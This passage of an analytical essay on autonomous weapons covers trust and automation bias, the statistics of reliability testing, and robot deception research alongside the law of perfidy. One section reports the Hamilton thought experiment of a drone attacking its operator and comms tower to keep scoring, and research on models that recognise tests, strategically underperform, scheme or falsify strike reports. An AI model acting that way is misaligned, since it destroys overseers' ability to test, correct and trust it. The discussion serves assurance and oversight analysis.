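Trainees were confident in their decisions even when those decisions were wrong, whatever the label. Their accounts of how the labels affected them don't match the model either. With blurred footage, they said a correct label had helped them in 37.7% of cases and a wrong one had harmed their decision in 45.2%.

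### Why the results differ

In the Australian clips the stranger and the object stayed on the screen, so trainees could compare the label with what they saw. Holbrook's participants had to rely on their memory of something shown for less than a second. This is probably the main reason the results differed. It also explains why many trainees reported that they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake, since Holbrook's participants had no way to notice mistakes.

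The advice also came in different forms. The robot waited for an answer, contradicted it and let the participant reconsider, whereas the trainees saw a label on a screen, which they could ignore without having to disagree with anyone. The trainees' military education may have contributed too, though neither study tested that.

Whether people take a machine's advice seems to depend more on how confident they are than on whether they are right. Holbrook's participants stuck to their answers when they felt sure of them, and the Australian trainees felt sure even when they were about to shoot someone holding a camera. Confidence kept both groups from following bad advice, but it would have kept them from following good advice too. An army that tried to reduce overtrust by making its soldiers more confident might therefore see more mistakes like the trainees'.

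### Cadets and civilians

Larger surveys help show how much these results depend on who takes part. Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. Participants then received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst, described as either thoroughly trained and tested or still in training. Regardless of this description, the researchers randomised whether the advice was correct.

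People changed 23% of their answers, counting rounds in which the adviser agreed and there was no reason to switch. Holbrook's 58% excludes those rounds. With them included, Holbrook's participants changed about 30% of their answers in the first experiment and 35% in the second, so the gap is modest.

The human analyst was just as persuasive in some conditions. People switched most often for the human when the advisers were well tested, but preferred the AI when the advisers were still in training. Much of the apparent deference to machines may therefore be ordinary willingness to take advice.

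Horowitz and Kahn also found that reliance on AI rose and then fell as people's knowledge and experience of it increased. The predicted switching rate was 20% for those with the least, about 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. They attribute this to a little knowledge making people overconfident. The pattern is plausible, but the experiment can't show that the least experienced were too averse to AI, because the advice was right only about half the time and they lost little by ignoring it.

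Kahn and colleagues repeated the task with 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 and compared them with 702 young, university-educated people from the earlier survey. The cadets switched much less often, although the rates differ between the paper's tables (14% against 23%) and its text (6.5% against 11.6%). The researchers conclude that the cadets had better calibrated trust, perhaps because of their training.

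A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that the cadets were better at the task. In the practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52%, which is hardly better than guessing. People who are good at a task have less reason to change their answers. The surveys also took place three years apart, while AI chatbots were becoming commonplace.

A second finding is better evidence that the cadets' trust was calibrated. They switched in 8.5% of cases when the survey described the adviser as well tested and in 4.6% when it described the adviser as still in training. The civilians switched about equally often in both cases. The cadets responded to the only information they had about the adviser's quality, and they cared little whether the adviser was a human or a machine.

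Cadets were more excited about AI than civilians were, and also more worried about its dangers. On balance, they rejected the claim that AI is more accurate than people, while civilians accepted it. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier surveys by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow in which some military respondents trusted AI in theory but held cautious views about how it should be used and overseen. None of these findings show how experienced officers behave under fire, and cadets answering a survey for course credit are not a close substitute for them.

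Attitudes to AI in general also differ from attitudes to weapons. In a late 2020 Ipsos poll of 28 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, about three in five respondents opposed the use of autonomous weapons. A person can hold that view and still defer to a targeting aid, because the poll measured opinions on what armies should be allowed to do, while a switching rate measures what someone does when unsure.

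There is even less evidence about armed guard robots. Holbrook and colleagues mention an older experiment in which people were more likely to obey a robot's strange request, such as throwing books in the rubbish, when the robot was physically in the room. People might obey a robot guarding a gate in the same way, but if it had a gun, their obedience would be poor evidence that they trusted it.

### Too little trust

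In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Researchers call this kind of behaviour algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's output in favour of their own judgement even when they have evidence that the machine is more reliable.

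In *Trust in the Machine*, US naval officer Montgomery (2019) argues that the Navy trusts its machines too little. She imagines a destroyer in the South China Sea whose captain has set the Aegis combat system to require an operator's permission before it fires. Supersonic missiles appear, the crew have less than five seconds to respond, and the ship is lost. In her view, American policy assumes that people will have time to use their judgement and that it will be better than the machine's.

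The first assumption is doubtful when a missile is seconds away. But her imaginary captain may not have trusted the machine too little. Montgomery herself warns that an accidental launch in those waters could look to China like an attack. A captain might think Aegis extremely reliable and still keep the inhibit switch on, because in peacetime false alarms far outnumber real attacks and one mistake could start a war. The same captain could sensibly turn the switch off once shooting had started.

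### What calibrates trust

People trust robots mainly according to how well the robots work. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) reports effect sizes from a 2021 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues as correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

| What varies | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|
| The robot's performance | 0.60 |
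| Its other attributes, such as transparency | 0.45 |
| The person's ability | 0.27 |
| Team factors | 0.27 |
| The person's characteristics, such as a general tendency to trust | 0.22 |
| The task | 0.17 |

A correlation of 0.60 means that performance accounts for about 36% of the variation in trust. Kalluri's paper gives inconsistent counts of the studies behind these figures, and few of them can have involved weapons. The figures show what raises trust but not what makes it accurate, and a talkative, transparent robot could win more trust than it deserves.

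People need to find out when a machine was wrong to learn how far to trust it. Kalluri cites an experiment in which operators adjusted to a robot's reliability within about 20 interactions, although their accuracy depended on clear feedback. Such feedback is often missing in war. The people who approve a strike may never learn who was in the building, and if their own side counts the dead as combatants by default, the feedback they do get will be misleading.

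Mistakes that people do notice strongly affect trust. Hancock and colleagues estimate that a failure lowers trust about one and a half times as much as a success raises it. The Australian trainees, who stopped trusting the labels after one error, fit this pattern.

Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more errors of automation bias with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Operators who have seen a long run of correct alarms have little practice in catching a wrong one. This is a problem for any plan to keep a person on the loop as a safeguard, because that person is likely to be least alert when the weapon is most reliable.

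Several remedies are meant to make people think before they defer. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring people to deliberate before they see the advice, or providing advice only on request. Such measures reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. But participants in Holbrook's own experiment had as long as they liked to decide before the robot gave its opinion, and they still deferred to it most of the time. Deliberation probably helps only when people still have evidence to examine, so an operator may need the original image or a second sensor more than extra time.

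CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes that interfaces also contribute to automation bias, even among highly trained users such as pilots. Webb and Hunt propose adjusting the robot as well as the person, with human teammates taking more control when trust falls too low for a task or the robot's abilities no longer suit it. This seems sensible for a robot searching a collapsed building but would be of little use against a missile five seconds away.

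For armies, the most direct approach is probably to train crews with scored exercises in which the machine sometimes fails and the crew finds out. The exercises would need a realistic error rate and realistic proportions of friends and enemies. A Patriot crew that practised only against missile raids would learn a level of trust suited to raids, and would then apply it when many of the aircraft overhead were friendly.

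## What would show that an autonomous weapon deserves trust?

A crew can trust a weapon the right amount only if somebody knows how often and where it fails. Armies mostly learn this by testing. Tests can show that a weapon does not fail often under test conditions, but they provide much less evidence about rare failures, untested conditions, or software that has changed since.

### Trials without a failure

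Suppose a weapon attacks the wrong thing in a fraction p of trials, and the trials are independent of one another. Its chance of getting through n trials without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1% and n is 299, that chance is just under 5%. So when a weapon passes about 300 trials without a mistake, either its error rate is below 1% or it has had a run of luck that a worse weapon would have less than one time in twenty. Statisticians say that the result supports an error rate below 1% at 95% confidence. (This does not mean there is a 95% chance that the weapon is that good, which also depends on how good one had reason to think it was beforehand.)

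If a system makes no errors in testing, its true error rate could still be as high as roughly three divided by the number of trials. Supporting an error rate below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 error-free trials. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of research on robots, the error rate could still be as high as 13.9% after 20 error-free trials and 5.8% after 50.

Even an error rate of 0.1% may not be good enough. In the illustration from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one mistake per thousand sorties meant 41 false alarms in 30 days. To support the claim that fewer than one false alarm should be expected in those 41,000 sorties, a tester would need about 123,000 trials without a mistake. Any failure raises the number of trials needed. Supporting the 1% claim takes 299 trials if there are no mistakes and 473 if there is one. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated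 Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) likewise finds that each further failure requires significantly more testing.

Makers of driverless cars also have difficulty proving reliability through testing. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that such cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to show how reliably they avoid deaths and injuries. Cars can at least be tested in ordinary traffic. An army could fly its targeting software over a real town without a warhead and record whom it would have attacked, but someone would then have to find out who those people were to judge whether the software had chosen correctly.

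Tests without a failure are still useful evidence. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much such a result should shift the odds between two possible error rates, one half the other. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, 520 trials without a failure shift the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result shifts the odds by a factor of only about 1.3. Kaur was writing about harmful answers from AI models, but the arithmetic is the same for weapons.

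Kaur also shows that a well-chosen test can replace many random ones. If a bad weapon fails a test nine times in ten and a good weapon fails it one time in ten, passing it once provides about as much evidence as 4,400 clean trials in the case of the rarer errors. This is a good reason to look for hard cases instead of repeating easy ones. But looking for failures shows only what can go wrong, and a commander also needs to know how often it will go wrong in use.

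All the figures for random trials assume that the trials are independent, which is hard to arrange. *Physical AI* notes that robot trials often share equipment and operators. Three hundred runs over the same desert range in one week of fine weather are closer to a handful of independent trials than to 300. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), by Salako and Zhao, concludes that assuming independence can make reliability estimates "extremely optimistic". Their other paper describes situations in which a spotless record gives less confidence than a record with some failures, presumably because a spotless record can be a sign that the tests repeated the same easy conditions.

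### How many of the people flagged are combatants

A classifier's error rates don't show how often an autonomous weapon would attack the wrong people unless we also know what share of the people it encounters are combatants. Suppose that 1,000 people are in view, 20 of them combatants, and the classifier flags 99% of combatants and 5% of everyone else. It would flag about 20 combatants and 49 other people, so only about 29% of those flagged would be combatants. A weapon that attacked everyone flagged would attack more than two non-combatants for each combatant.

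This classifier correctly labels 95% of the people in view, but one that never flagged anybody would correctly label 98%. High accuracy therefore does not show that a classifier is useful. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) makes the same point with an imaginary program that is almost always right but useless, because it always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack.

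The same classifier does far better in different company:

| Combatants among 1,000 people | Combatants flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 49 | 29% |
| 200 | 198 | 40 | 83% |
| 500 | 495 | 25 | 95% |
| 800 | 792 | 10 | 99% |

A laboratory that tested the system on equal numbers of combatants and civilians would find that 95% of its flags were right. An army that relied on this figure in a market town would greatly overestimate how often the flags were right. The top row is also plausible. According to a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), many fighters in modern wars wear no uniform and move among civilians.

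The classifier in the example flags 99% of combatants and 5% of civilians, so it is about 20 times as likely to flag a combatant as a civilian. For half its flags to be right, that ratio must be at least 49, the number of civilians per combatant. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which concerns predictions of violent crime, gives the equivalent ratio as 99 when one person in a hundred is a true case. In the example, the classifier would have to flag no more than about 2% of civilians for half its flags to be right, and about 0.2% for nine in ten. Supporting the 0.2% figure at 95% confidence would require testing the classifier on about 1,300 civilians without flagging any.

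Engineers can make the classifier stricter by requiring more matching features. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) shows that false alarms then fall very quickly, but past a certain point the system also misses more of the people it is meant to find. Someone has to choose between these errors, and the choice may be hidden in a contract. The Department of Defense gives the example of a chemical weapons detector whose makers are paid for catching attacks. Training the detector for that goal tends to produce more false alarms, perhaps so many that it is unusable.

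A second sensor also helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it had the same error rates but its errors were independent of the first sensor's, 89% of the people flagged by both would be combatants. But a video camera and a thermal camera could both mistake a farmer with a long-handled tool for a rifleman.

Mistakes may also fall mainly on one group, which an average error rate would hide. An opinion piece in BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper, cites a study for the British Home Office in which face recognition, in certain settings, produced false matches for 4% of Asian faces and 0.04% of white ones.

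### Test ranges and battlefields

Engineers can test an aircraft at some combinations of speed and altitude and estimate its performance at the rest, because performance usually changes smoothly between them. They can predict from physics where it will not, such as near the speed of sound.

According to the Department of Defense guidebook, this approach fails for many systems that learn from data. A tiny change in the input can sharply change the output, and the inputs that cause failures may be scattered among those the system handles well instead of lying at the edges. For most such systems, no theory predicts where performance will change abruptly. The guidebook therefore describes comprehensive testing as "no longer feasible" for many AI components. It recommends measuring worst-case as well as average performance and using each result to choose the next test.

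In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), M. L. Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, shows how an image classifier failed on ordinary vehicles in odd positions, such as a school bus on its side. Such positions are rare on roads but normal on battlefields. Computer vision has improved much since 2019, so her examples are weak evidence of what current systems would get wrong. However, the guidebook's more recent account of brittleness is a reason to still take the general problem seriously.

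Test data can also be too similar to training data. If a weapon was trained on pictures of tanks on one range, passing a test on other pictures from that range is very little evidence that it can recognize tanks elsewhere. The guidebook says there are generally no good measures of whether the data match the conditions of use, so for now experts have to judge.

Simulation lets testers try thousands of situations that would be too dangerous or expensive to stage. But a simulator contains only what its builders put in, and a learned system may respond to real-world details they left out, such as glare or dust. Live tests can check the simulator only for the few conditions that testers have staged.

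An enemy further widens the gap between test and field because he can study the weapon and change his behaviour after testing ends. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) argues that a stricter test cannot by itself constrain someone who intervenes after it ends. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024) reviewed 45 articles on autonomous weapons and likewise concluded that nobody can fully assure the weapons' reliability in operations.

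Military institutions have been slow to develop adequate tests for AI. A study by the American National Academies, reported by Federal News Network, found that the Air Force could not test AI nearly as rigorously as it tested other weapons. The U.S. Department of Defense has since issued a manual on operational testing, which took effect in December 2024, and followed its AI guidebook with the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). These documents offer guidance on what to look for in testing but can't supply the missing theory.

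### Software that changes after approval

A test result applies to the version that was tested. If engineers retrain a weapon's software after 3,000 clean trials, the new version may be better on average and still fail in situations where the old one did not. Strictly, the count of clean trials restarts at zero. In practice, the old record still provides some evidence if the change is small, but it is hard to say how much, because small changes to a learned system do not always have small effects.

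If a weapon keeps learning during a mission, nobody has tested the version that attacks. An army can avoid this by freezing the software before each mission and releasing updates only after testing them.

Frozen software has its own problem, which engineers call drift. Conditions change after the software is fixed, for example when the enemy paints his vehicles or buys civilian trucks, or when the army sends the weapon to another country. Engineers usually detect drift by comparing what the sensors now record with the data used in training and testing. This shows that conditions have changed, but not whether the weapon has been attacking the right targets, and in war there is often no one to check.

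The American rules require that engineers be able to reprogram an autonomous weapon quickly when it does something unintended, but the guidebook says that a changed system may need fresh validation and recertification. An army at war will be tempted to reprogram the weapon and put off the new checks. The military ethics card *What does “trust” mean in relation to AI systems?* explains that British policy calls for assessment throughout a system's life. That is sensible, but it means keeping test teams and ranges running for as long as the weapon is in service.

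### Limits while the weapon is running

Since testers can't find every fault beforehand, engineers also try to contain faults during use. One method, run-time assurance, pairs the learned system with a simpler, more dependable one. A monitor continually selects which of the two to use. It may check whether the sensor input falls outside the range of the training data, or whether a slight change in the input would change the learned system's output.

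For a drone looking for tanks, the simple alternative could be to hold fire and fly home, but a gun defending a ship against a missile may lose the ship if it holds fire. If the alternative is a human operator, he has to be awake, informed and quick enough to take over. The monitor needs testing as well, because it has to detect that conditions have changed, and Danks said engineers are not necessarily good at building machines that do this.

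Limits on place, time and target type are cruder and easier to verify. A program that forbids attacks outside a marked area, or after twenty minutes, follows rules that a person wrote, and ordinary software testing can cover most of what it does. Such limits also leave testers fewer conditions to cover. They let a commander pick a place where most of the people are combatants, which moves the weapon down the table above without any improvement in its software. A short time limit also gives the place less time to change after the commander last looked at it.

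None of these limits makes the weapon better at telling people apart inside the area. It could attack a family that drives in during the permitted time without breaking its limits on area or duration. A limit on target type is also weaker than it looks if the weapon relies on its own classifier to enforce it, because a weapon restricted to tanks can still attack anything its software classifies as a tank. A boundary works only while the weapon can determine its location, which an enemy may try to prevent.

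### Does unreliability rule a weapon out?

Critics argue that if these weapons cannot reliably tell combatants from civilians, armies must not use them at all. Wood replies in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* that a weapon is reliable or unreliable only for a given task, in a given place, in the hands of given people. A rifle that never jams in a laboratory may jam in a sandy desert, and a marine who keeps the sand out of it will have less trouble than a novice. If a weapon is unreliable under one set of conditions, that is a reason not to use it under those conditions, but it does not support a general ban.

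Wood also distinguishes unreliable weapons from reliable ones that people misuse. An anti-radiation missile homes in on the strongest radio source within its search area and generally cannot tell a military transmitter from a civilian one. If someone fires it where both are present and it hits the civilian one, the missile has done what its makers said it would, so Wood blames the person who fired it.

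Wood's most favourable case is a trench system with no civilians in it. An army may shell such a place without making a fresh judgement for each shell, so he thinks it could arguably also send in unsupervised autonomous drones for a limited time. Soldiers in the trench may try to surrender, but that is a problem with shelling too. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, from the American defence think tank CNAS, similarly suggests that autonomous weapons could probably be used lawfully in limited situations, such as undersea or against military vehicles where there are no civilians. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics define autonomous weapons too broadly and misunderstand the duty of distinction.

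Wood is right that a weapon's unreliability in a crowded city is no objection to using it against submarines. The comparison with the rifle is weaker, because armies know that sand jams rifles. If a learned system fails unpredictably, a commander may not know which places to avoid. Wood's argument works best for weapons whose limits are known, and for places where a mistake would hit nothing that matters. It gives much less support to a weapon that hunts for people in a town. Written restrictions also do little good if an army under pressure ignores them.

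### Certifying the weapon instead of each attack

Cummings instead concludes from the faults she describes that requiring meaningful human control of each attack demands something people are bad at. In 1994, human control at every step did not stop two American F-15 pilots from mistaking two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq for Iraqi ones and shooting them down, killing all 26 people on board. One investigation counted 130 human errors behind the accident.

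She proposes "meaningful human certification" at two levels. Senior officers would certify that a target is legitimate and specify under what conditions. The weapon's design would need its own certificate, based on rigorous tests showing that the weapon identifies targets and responds to unexpected events better than people in similar circumstances. She would also end American manufacturers' legal protection when their weapons cause accidents. She thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets the standard for fixed, well-mapped targets, but in 2019 she thought no weapon met it for moving targets or soon would.

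This approach is attractive because it moves the important decisions to a time when people can think, and compares the weapon with actual soldiers instead of ideal ones. If a certified weapon killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, refusing to use it would need a strong justification.

But the proposal depends on a test that, as Cummings admits, engineers do not yet know how to design. Showing that a weapon outperforms people also takes many trials. *Physical AI* notes that success rates of 60% and 70% over 20 trials may differ only by chance. If people err in 2% of attacks and a weapon in 1%, a tester needs roughly 2,300 trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The human trials are also unrealistic, because volunteers at a screen do not behave like frightened pilots.

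Certification also cannot prevent errors caused by wrong targeting information. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists, because intelligence officers had supplied the wrong coordinates. A certified weapon would have hit the embassy too. A certificate also covers only the conditions that testers examined, so someone still has to judge before each mission whether the current conditions are among them. Because it depends on that judgement, certification looks more like a supplement to human control than a replacement for it.

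### Could a weapon mislead its own side?

Everything so far assumes that a weapon behaves in tests much as it would in the same conditions elsewhere. A famous story from 2023 seemed to show a drone turning on its operator. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who headed AI testing for the US Air Force, told a London conference about a drone that earned points for destroying missile sites but needed a human's permission to strike. In Hamilton's account, the drone killed the operator when he refused permission. After its trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

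Many newspapers reported this as a simulation the Air Force had run. Hamilton then said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment. The Air Force denied running any such simulation. No drone killed anyone, even in a simulation, so the story is not evidence of how weapons behave.

Hamilton's thought experiment illustrates a known fault called reward hacking, in which a learning system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. The Department of Defense tells testers to look for it. A real case would probably be less dramatic than Hamilton's. For example, a drone might learn to find dummy tanks by the tyre tracks around them, and its high score would then mislead the testers even though the drone had not tried to deceive them.

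General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, are harder to assess. Research in 2025 and 2026 found that some of them can recognise a test, and that they sometimes deceive the people they work for. Kaur notes that models can strategically underperform on tests they detect. In a weapon, it would be worse if a model showed restraint whenever it recognised a test and behaved differently in the field. Running more trials of such a model would not help, because 3,000 clean results would show only how it behaves in tests.

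*Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) recommends that military testers check models for "scheming", which roughly means pursuing aims they hide from their overseers. It acknowledges that nobody can yet say precisely how much scheming in a test is too much, and suggests that the acceptable rate might be zero for some uses. An army can require zero failures in testing, but it can't prove that the true rate is zero, however many tests a model passes.

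An autonomous weapon could mislead commanders as well as testers. If the same model chose the targets and wrote the report of the attack, a false report could hide a wrongful strike. Investigators could check the report against an independent record, such as raw sensor data that the model could not alter.

There is no public evidence that a general-purpose model chooses targets in any fielded weapon. The Phalanx and the Harpy use much narrower software, which cannot recognize a test. Still, whether to trust a general-purpose model with that task has become a practical question. According to BusinessDay, the Pentagon demanded that AI companies accept "all lawful use" of their models on classified networks, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to allow their use in autonomous weapons. That dispute was about permission and does not show that anyone has built such a weapon.

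## May a military robot deceive, and how would it decide to?

The laws of war allow a military robot to deceive an enemy about where it is or what it is about to do, but they forbid an army to kill people by disguising the robot as an ambulance. Within those limits, engineers have to decide when a robot should deceive and how it should choose the deception. The founding work is *Acting Deceptively* (2011), in which the Georgia Tech roboticists Wagner and Arkin described a method and tried it in simulations and on small robots, partly funded by the US Navy's research office.

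### When a deception would pay

Wagner and Arkin imagine a valuable robot at a base that attackers are about to overrun. The robot can hide in any of three corridors, and the soldiers looking for it can search only one. An outcome matrix lists what each side gains or loses under every combination of choices. Here the robot gets 10 if it stays hidden and −10 if the soldiers find it, though these numbers are arbitrary.

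| | Robot hides left | Robot hides centre | Robot hides right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers search left | −10 | +10 | +10 |
| Soldiers search centre | +10 | −10 | +10 |
| Soldiers search right | +10 | +10 | −10 |

The soldiers get the same numbers with the signs reversed.

From such a matrix, the robot can calculate how much its result depends on what the other party does, and how far the two parties' interests agree, on a scale from −1 (complete conflict) to 1 (complete agreement). Here the result depends heavily on the soldiers, whose choice can change it by 20. Under a test published by Wagner and Arkin (2009), a situation warrants deception only if the robot depends heavily on the other party and their interests conflict. A robot gains nothing by fooling people who cannot affect it, and if both sides want the same outcome, telling the truth should work better.

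"Warrants" means only that deception would probably pay. The test has no moral content.

Wagner and Arkin applied the test to five standard situations from game theory to see whether it identifies when people deceive. To pass, a situation had to score above 0.49 for dependence and below −0.33 for agreement. Pure competition passed, as did the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by betraying a partner who cooperates. Cooperation failed, and so did a "trust" situation such as lending money to a friend. Wagner and Arkin called the game of chicken a borderline case, although the paper gives it the same two scores as the trust situation. The cut-off for dependence may also have been chosen to fit the examples, since pure competition scored 0.5, just above it. The comparison is weak evidence about human behaviour, and the researchers call for psychological experiments.

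### Choosing what to fake

Suppose the robot has picked the left corridor. It first needs a model of what the searchers can do, what they want and what they can sense. Their sensors matter because, for example, muddy tracks won't fool a machine that has only a microphone.

Next the robot works out which false beliefs in the soldiers would help it. It finds the choice of theirs that would harm it most, searching the left corridor, and makes that choice look worse to them and the others look better. In the experiments it shifted each value by 20, so searching left would appear to be worth −10 to the soldiers instead of +10, and searching either other corridor would appear to be worth +10. Wagner and Arkin call this false picture the induced matrix.

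The robot then goes through the signals it can produce, predicts how each would change the searchers' beliefs, and picks the one that would bring them closest to the false belief it is trying to create. It makes these predictions with a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities that connects the robot's location to heat, sound and tracks. In the paper's example, if all three signals point to the right-hand corridor, the searchers should think there is a 93% chance that the robot is there and about a 3.5% chance for each of the other corridors. Finally, the robot must lay the false trail and hide before the searchers choose a corridor.

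If the soldiers search at random, the robot escapes two times in three, and its expected result is 3.3 (⅔ × 10 − ⅓ × 10). If it leaves false tracks leading to the centre, and the soldiers believe them 60% of the time and otherwise search at random, its expected result rises to 7.3 (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3.3).

The 60% is an illustration, and the gain also depends on what soldiers do when they recognise the trick. They might rule out the centre and toss a coin between left and right. The robot's expected payoff against those soldiers would be 0, which would lower the trail's overall value from 7.3 to 6. In that case, if soldiers believed the trail less than a third of the time, the robot would do better to leave no tracks. Soldiers could also ignore every trail and search at random, which would hold the robot to 3.3 however good its signals were.

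Deception therefore works here only because some soldiers draw the wrong conclusion. Wagner and Arkin recognise that the soldiers may know about fake trails, that the robot may know they know, and so on without end. They kept this regress out of their experiments by having the two sides meet only once, with no chance to learn from earlier games.

### The experiments

In one simulation, a program faced 1,000 situations with random payoffs, and 19.1% of them passed the test for deception. A program that deceived in those cases scored significantly better on average than one that never deceived, even when the deception worked only 80% of the time. But the experimenters set the success rate themselves, so the simulation measured the benefit of successful deception and not how hard it is to deceive successfully.

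A second simulation tested whether knowing its opponent helps a robot hide. The searching robot was one of eight types, with any combination of infrared, hearing and vision, or no sensors. The hiding robot could ask up to three questions about these sensors, and the searcher always answered honestly. The hider escaped 78% of the time with no questions and 95% of the time with three. If the searcher had searched at random, the hider would have escaped about 67% of the time.

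The higher figure follows almost directly from the set-up. Seven of the eight types had at least one sensor. If each of them followed any signal it could detect, and the eighth guessed, a fully informed hider would escape about 96% of the time. The simulation confirms that a deceiver should know what its target can sense, but it provides little evidence about targets that doubt what they sense.

The last experiment used Rovios, small wheeled robots with webcams. Coloured markers stood along the routes to three hiding places, and a robot driving past usually knocked some of them over. The hider learned which pattern of fallen markers went with each place. It then drove as if towards one place, knocked over the matching markers and turned off to another. The searcher, which had learned the patterns separately, looked at the markers and went to the place that matched them.

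The deception worked in 15 of 20 trials, but this is weak evidence because a searcher guessing at random would have missed the hider in about 13, and would have missed it in 15 or more about 30% of the time. The 13 trials in which the hider knocked over the right markers are stronger evidence. The searcher went to the wrong place in all of them, which had only about a 1 in 200 chance of happening by luck. All five failures came from the hider's clumsy driving. In Georgia Tech's press release, Wagner said that the results "weren't perfect" but showed real robots learning and using deceptive signals. His description is fair, though the searcher was a robot programmed to rely on the markers.

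### Squirrels, babblers and later work

Arkin's laboratory then looked to animals for other kinds of deception. Tree squirrels normally visit the places where they have stored food, but when a rival is nearby they may visit empty ones instead. Shim and Arkin (2012), in *Biologically-Inspired Deceptive Behavior for a Robot*, programmed a simulated robot to do the same. Over 30 runs of each version, a simulated thief took an average of 10.4 minutes to find and raid the robot's stores, compared with 7.69 minutes when the robot patrolled without deception. A robot guarding an ammunition dump could use the same trick. But the simulated thief was easy to mislead, because it judged whether a place held anything only by how long the guard stayed there.

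Another simulation concerned bluffing. According to Georgia Tech, Arabian babblers sometimes join other birds in harassing a predator until it gives up. A weak bird that joins the mob is pretending to be stronger than it is. Arkin's *Robots that Need to Mislead* reports that bluffing works best when the bluffers bring the mob up to the minimum size needed to drive off the predator. In smaller mobs, complete honesty led to the fewest deaths, because the predator attacked anyway and caught the weak birds that had joined. An army considering adding unarmed drones to a few armed ones to appear stronger would face a similar calculation.

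Arkin cautioned that the field was at an early stage and that deceiving someone repeatedly would require a far better model of that person. Later research has studied repeated deception. *A Dynamic Game Framework for Rational and Persistent Robot Deception* (2019) models robots that interact over several stages, each with private information and each expecting the other to deceive. It looks for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception* (2019) tested a simulated robot that tried to deceive human users repeatedly. Most of them said they found it entertaining, though soldiers presumably would not.

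*Online Learning of Deceptive Policies under Intermittent Observation* (2025) studies robots that learn to deceive someone who watches them only part of the time. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) reverses the original game. An autonomous robot searches, while a person hides by steering another robot with a joystick. The searching robot knows which routes the person might take and tries to make them reveal their choice. In the trials with real robots, the person hiding was one of the researchers. The mathematics has advanced a good deal since 2011, but these studies still provide little evidence about how well a robot could deceive a wary enemy.

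### Ruses and perfidy

Ruses of war are lawful. *Perfidy and ruses of war*, from NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE), gives camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples. Perfidy is a narrower category of deception, which invites an enemy to trust that the law protects someone, with the intention of betraying that trust. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy this way. According to the ICRC's *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010), 169 states had joined the protocol by April 2010. The United States and Israel are not parties, and they dispute which kinds of harm the ban covers.

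The ban on perfidy leaves room for other kinds of deception. At Khafji in 1991, Iraqi tanks approached coalition troops with their turrets pointing backwards and then opened fire. University of Birmingham's *Mistakes, Machines and Misinformation* explains that this was not perfidy, because a reversed turret is not a recognised sign of surrender. It also says that an army may create false electronic images and alter data in the enemy's computers. A robot's muddy tracks would be lawful for the same reason, since they mislead soldiers about where the robot is, not about its legal status.

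Some deception is prohibited in war. Nigeria's Supreme Court held in 1972, in a case arising from the Biafran war, that rebels must not pretend to be civilians while carrying out military operations. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later relied on the decision, according to Case Matrix Network. The Ukrainian Red Cross' *What Is Perfidy and Why Is It Prohibited under International Humanitarian Law?* gives the example of a fighter who pretends to be wounded and kills the person who comes to help. Part of the harm is that soldiers who have seen this trick will be slower to help people who really are wounded.

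A robot that displayed a red cross only to avoid capture would probably not commit perfidy, since nobody would be killed, injured or captured. Its army would still break separate rules against misusing the emblem. Case Matrix Network notes that the statute of the International Criminal Court covers treacherous killing and wounding but not capture.

Another limit on ruses is that altered data must not lead the enemy to mistake civilians for a lawful target and attack them. Wagner and Arkin's method, as they tested it, includes only the deceiver and the searcher. If tracks leading to a family's house were the most convincing, it would select them regardless of the family's safety. An engineer would have to add the family to the matrix or forbid such tracks.

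### Perfidy without intent

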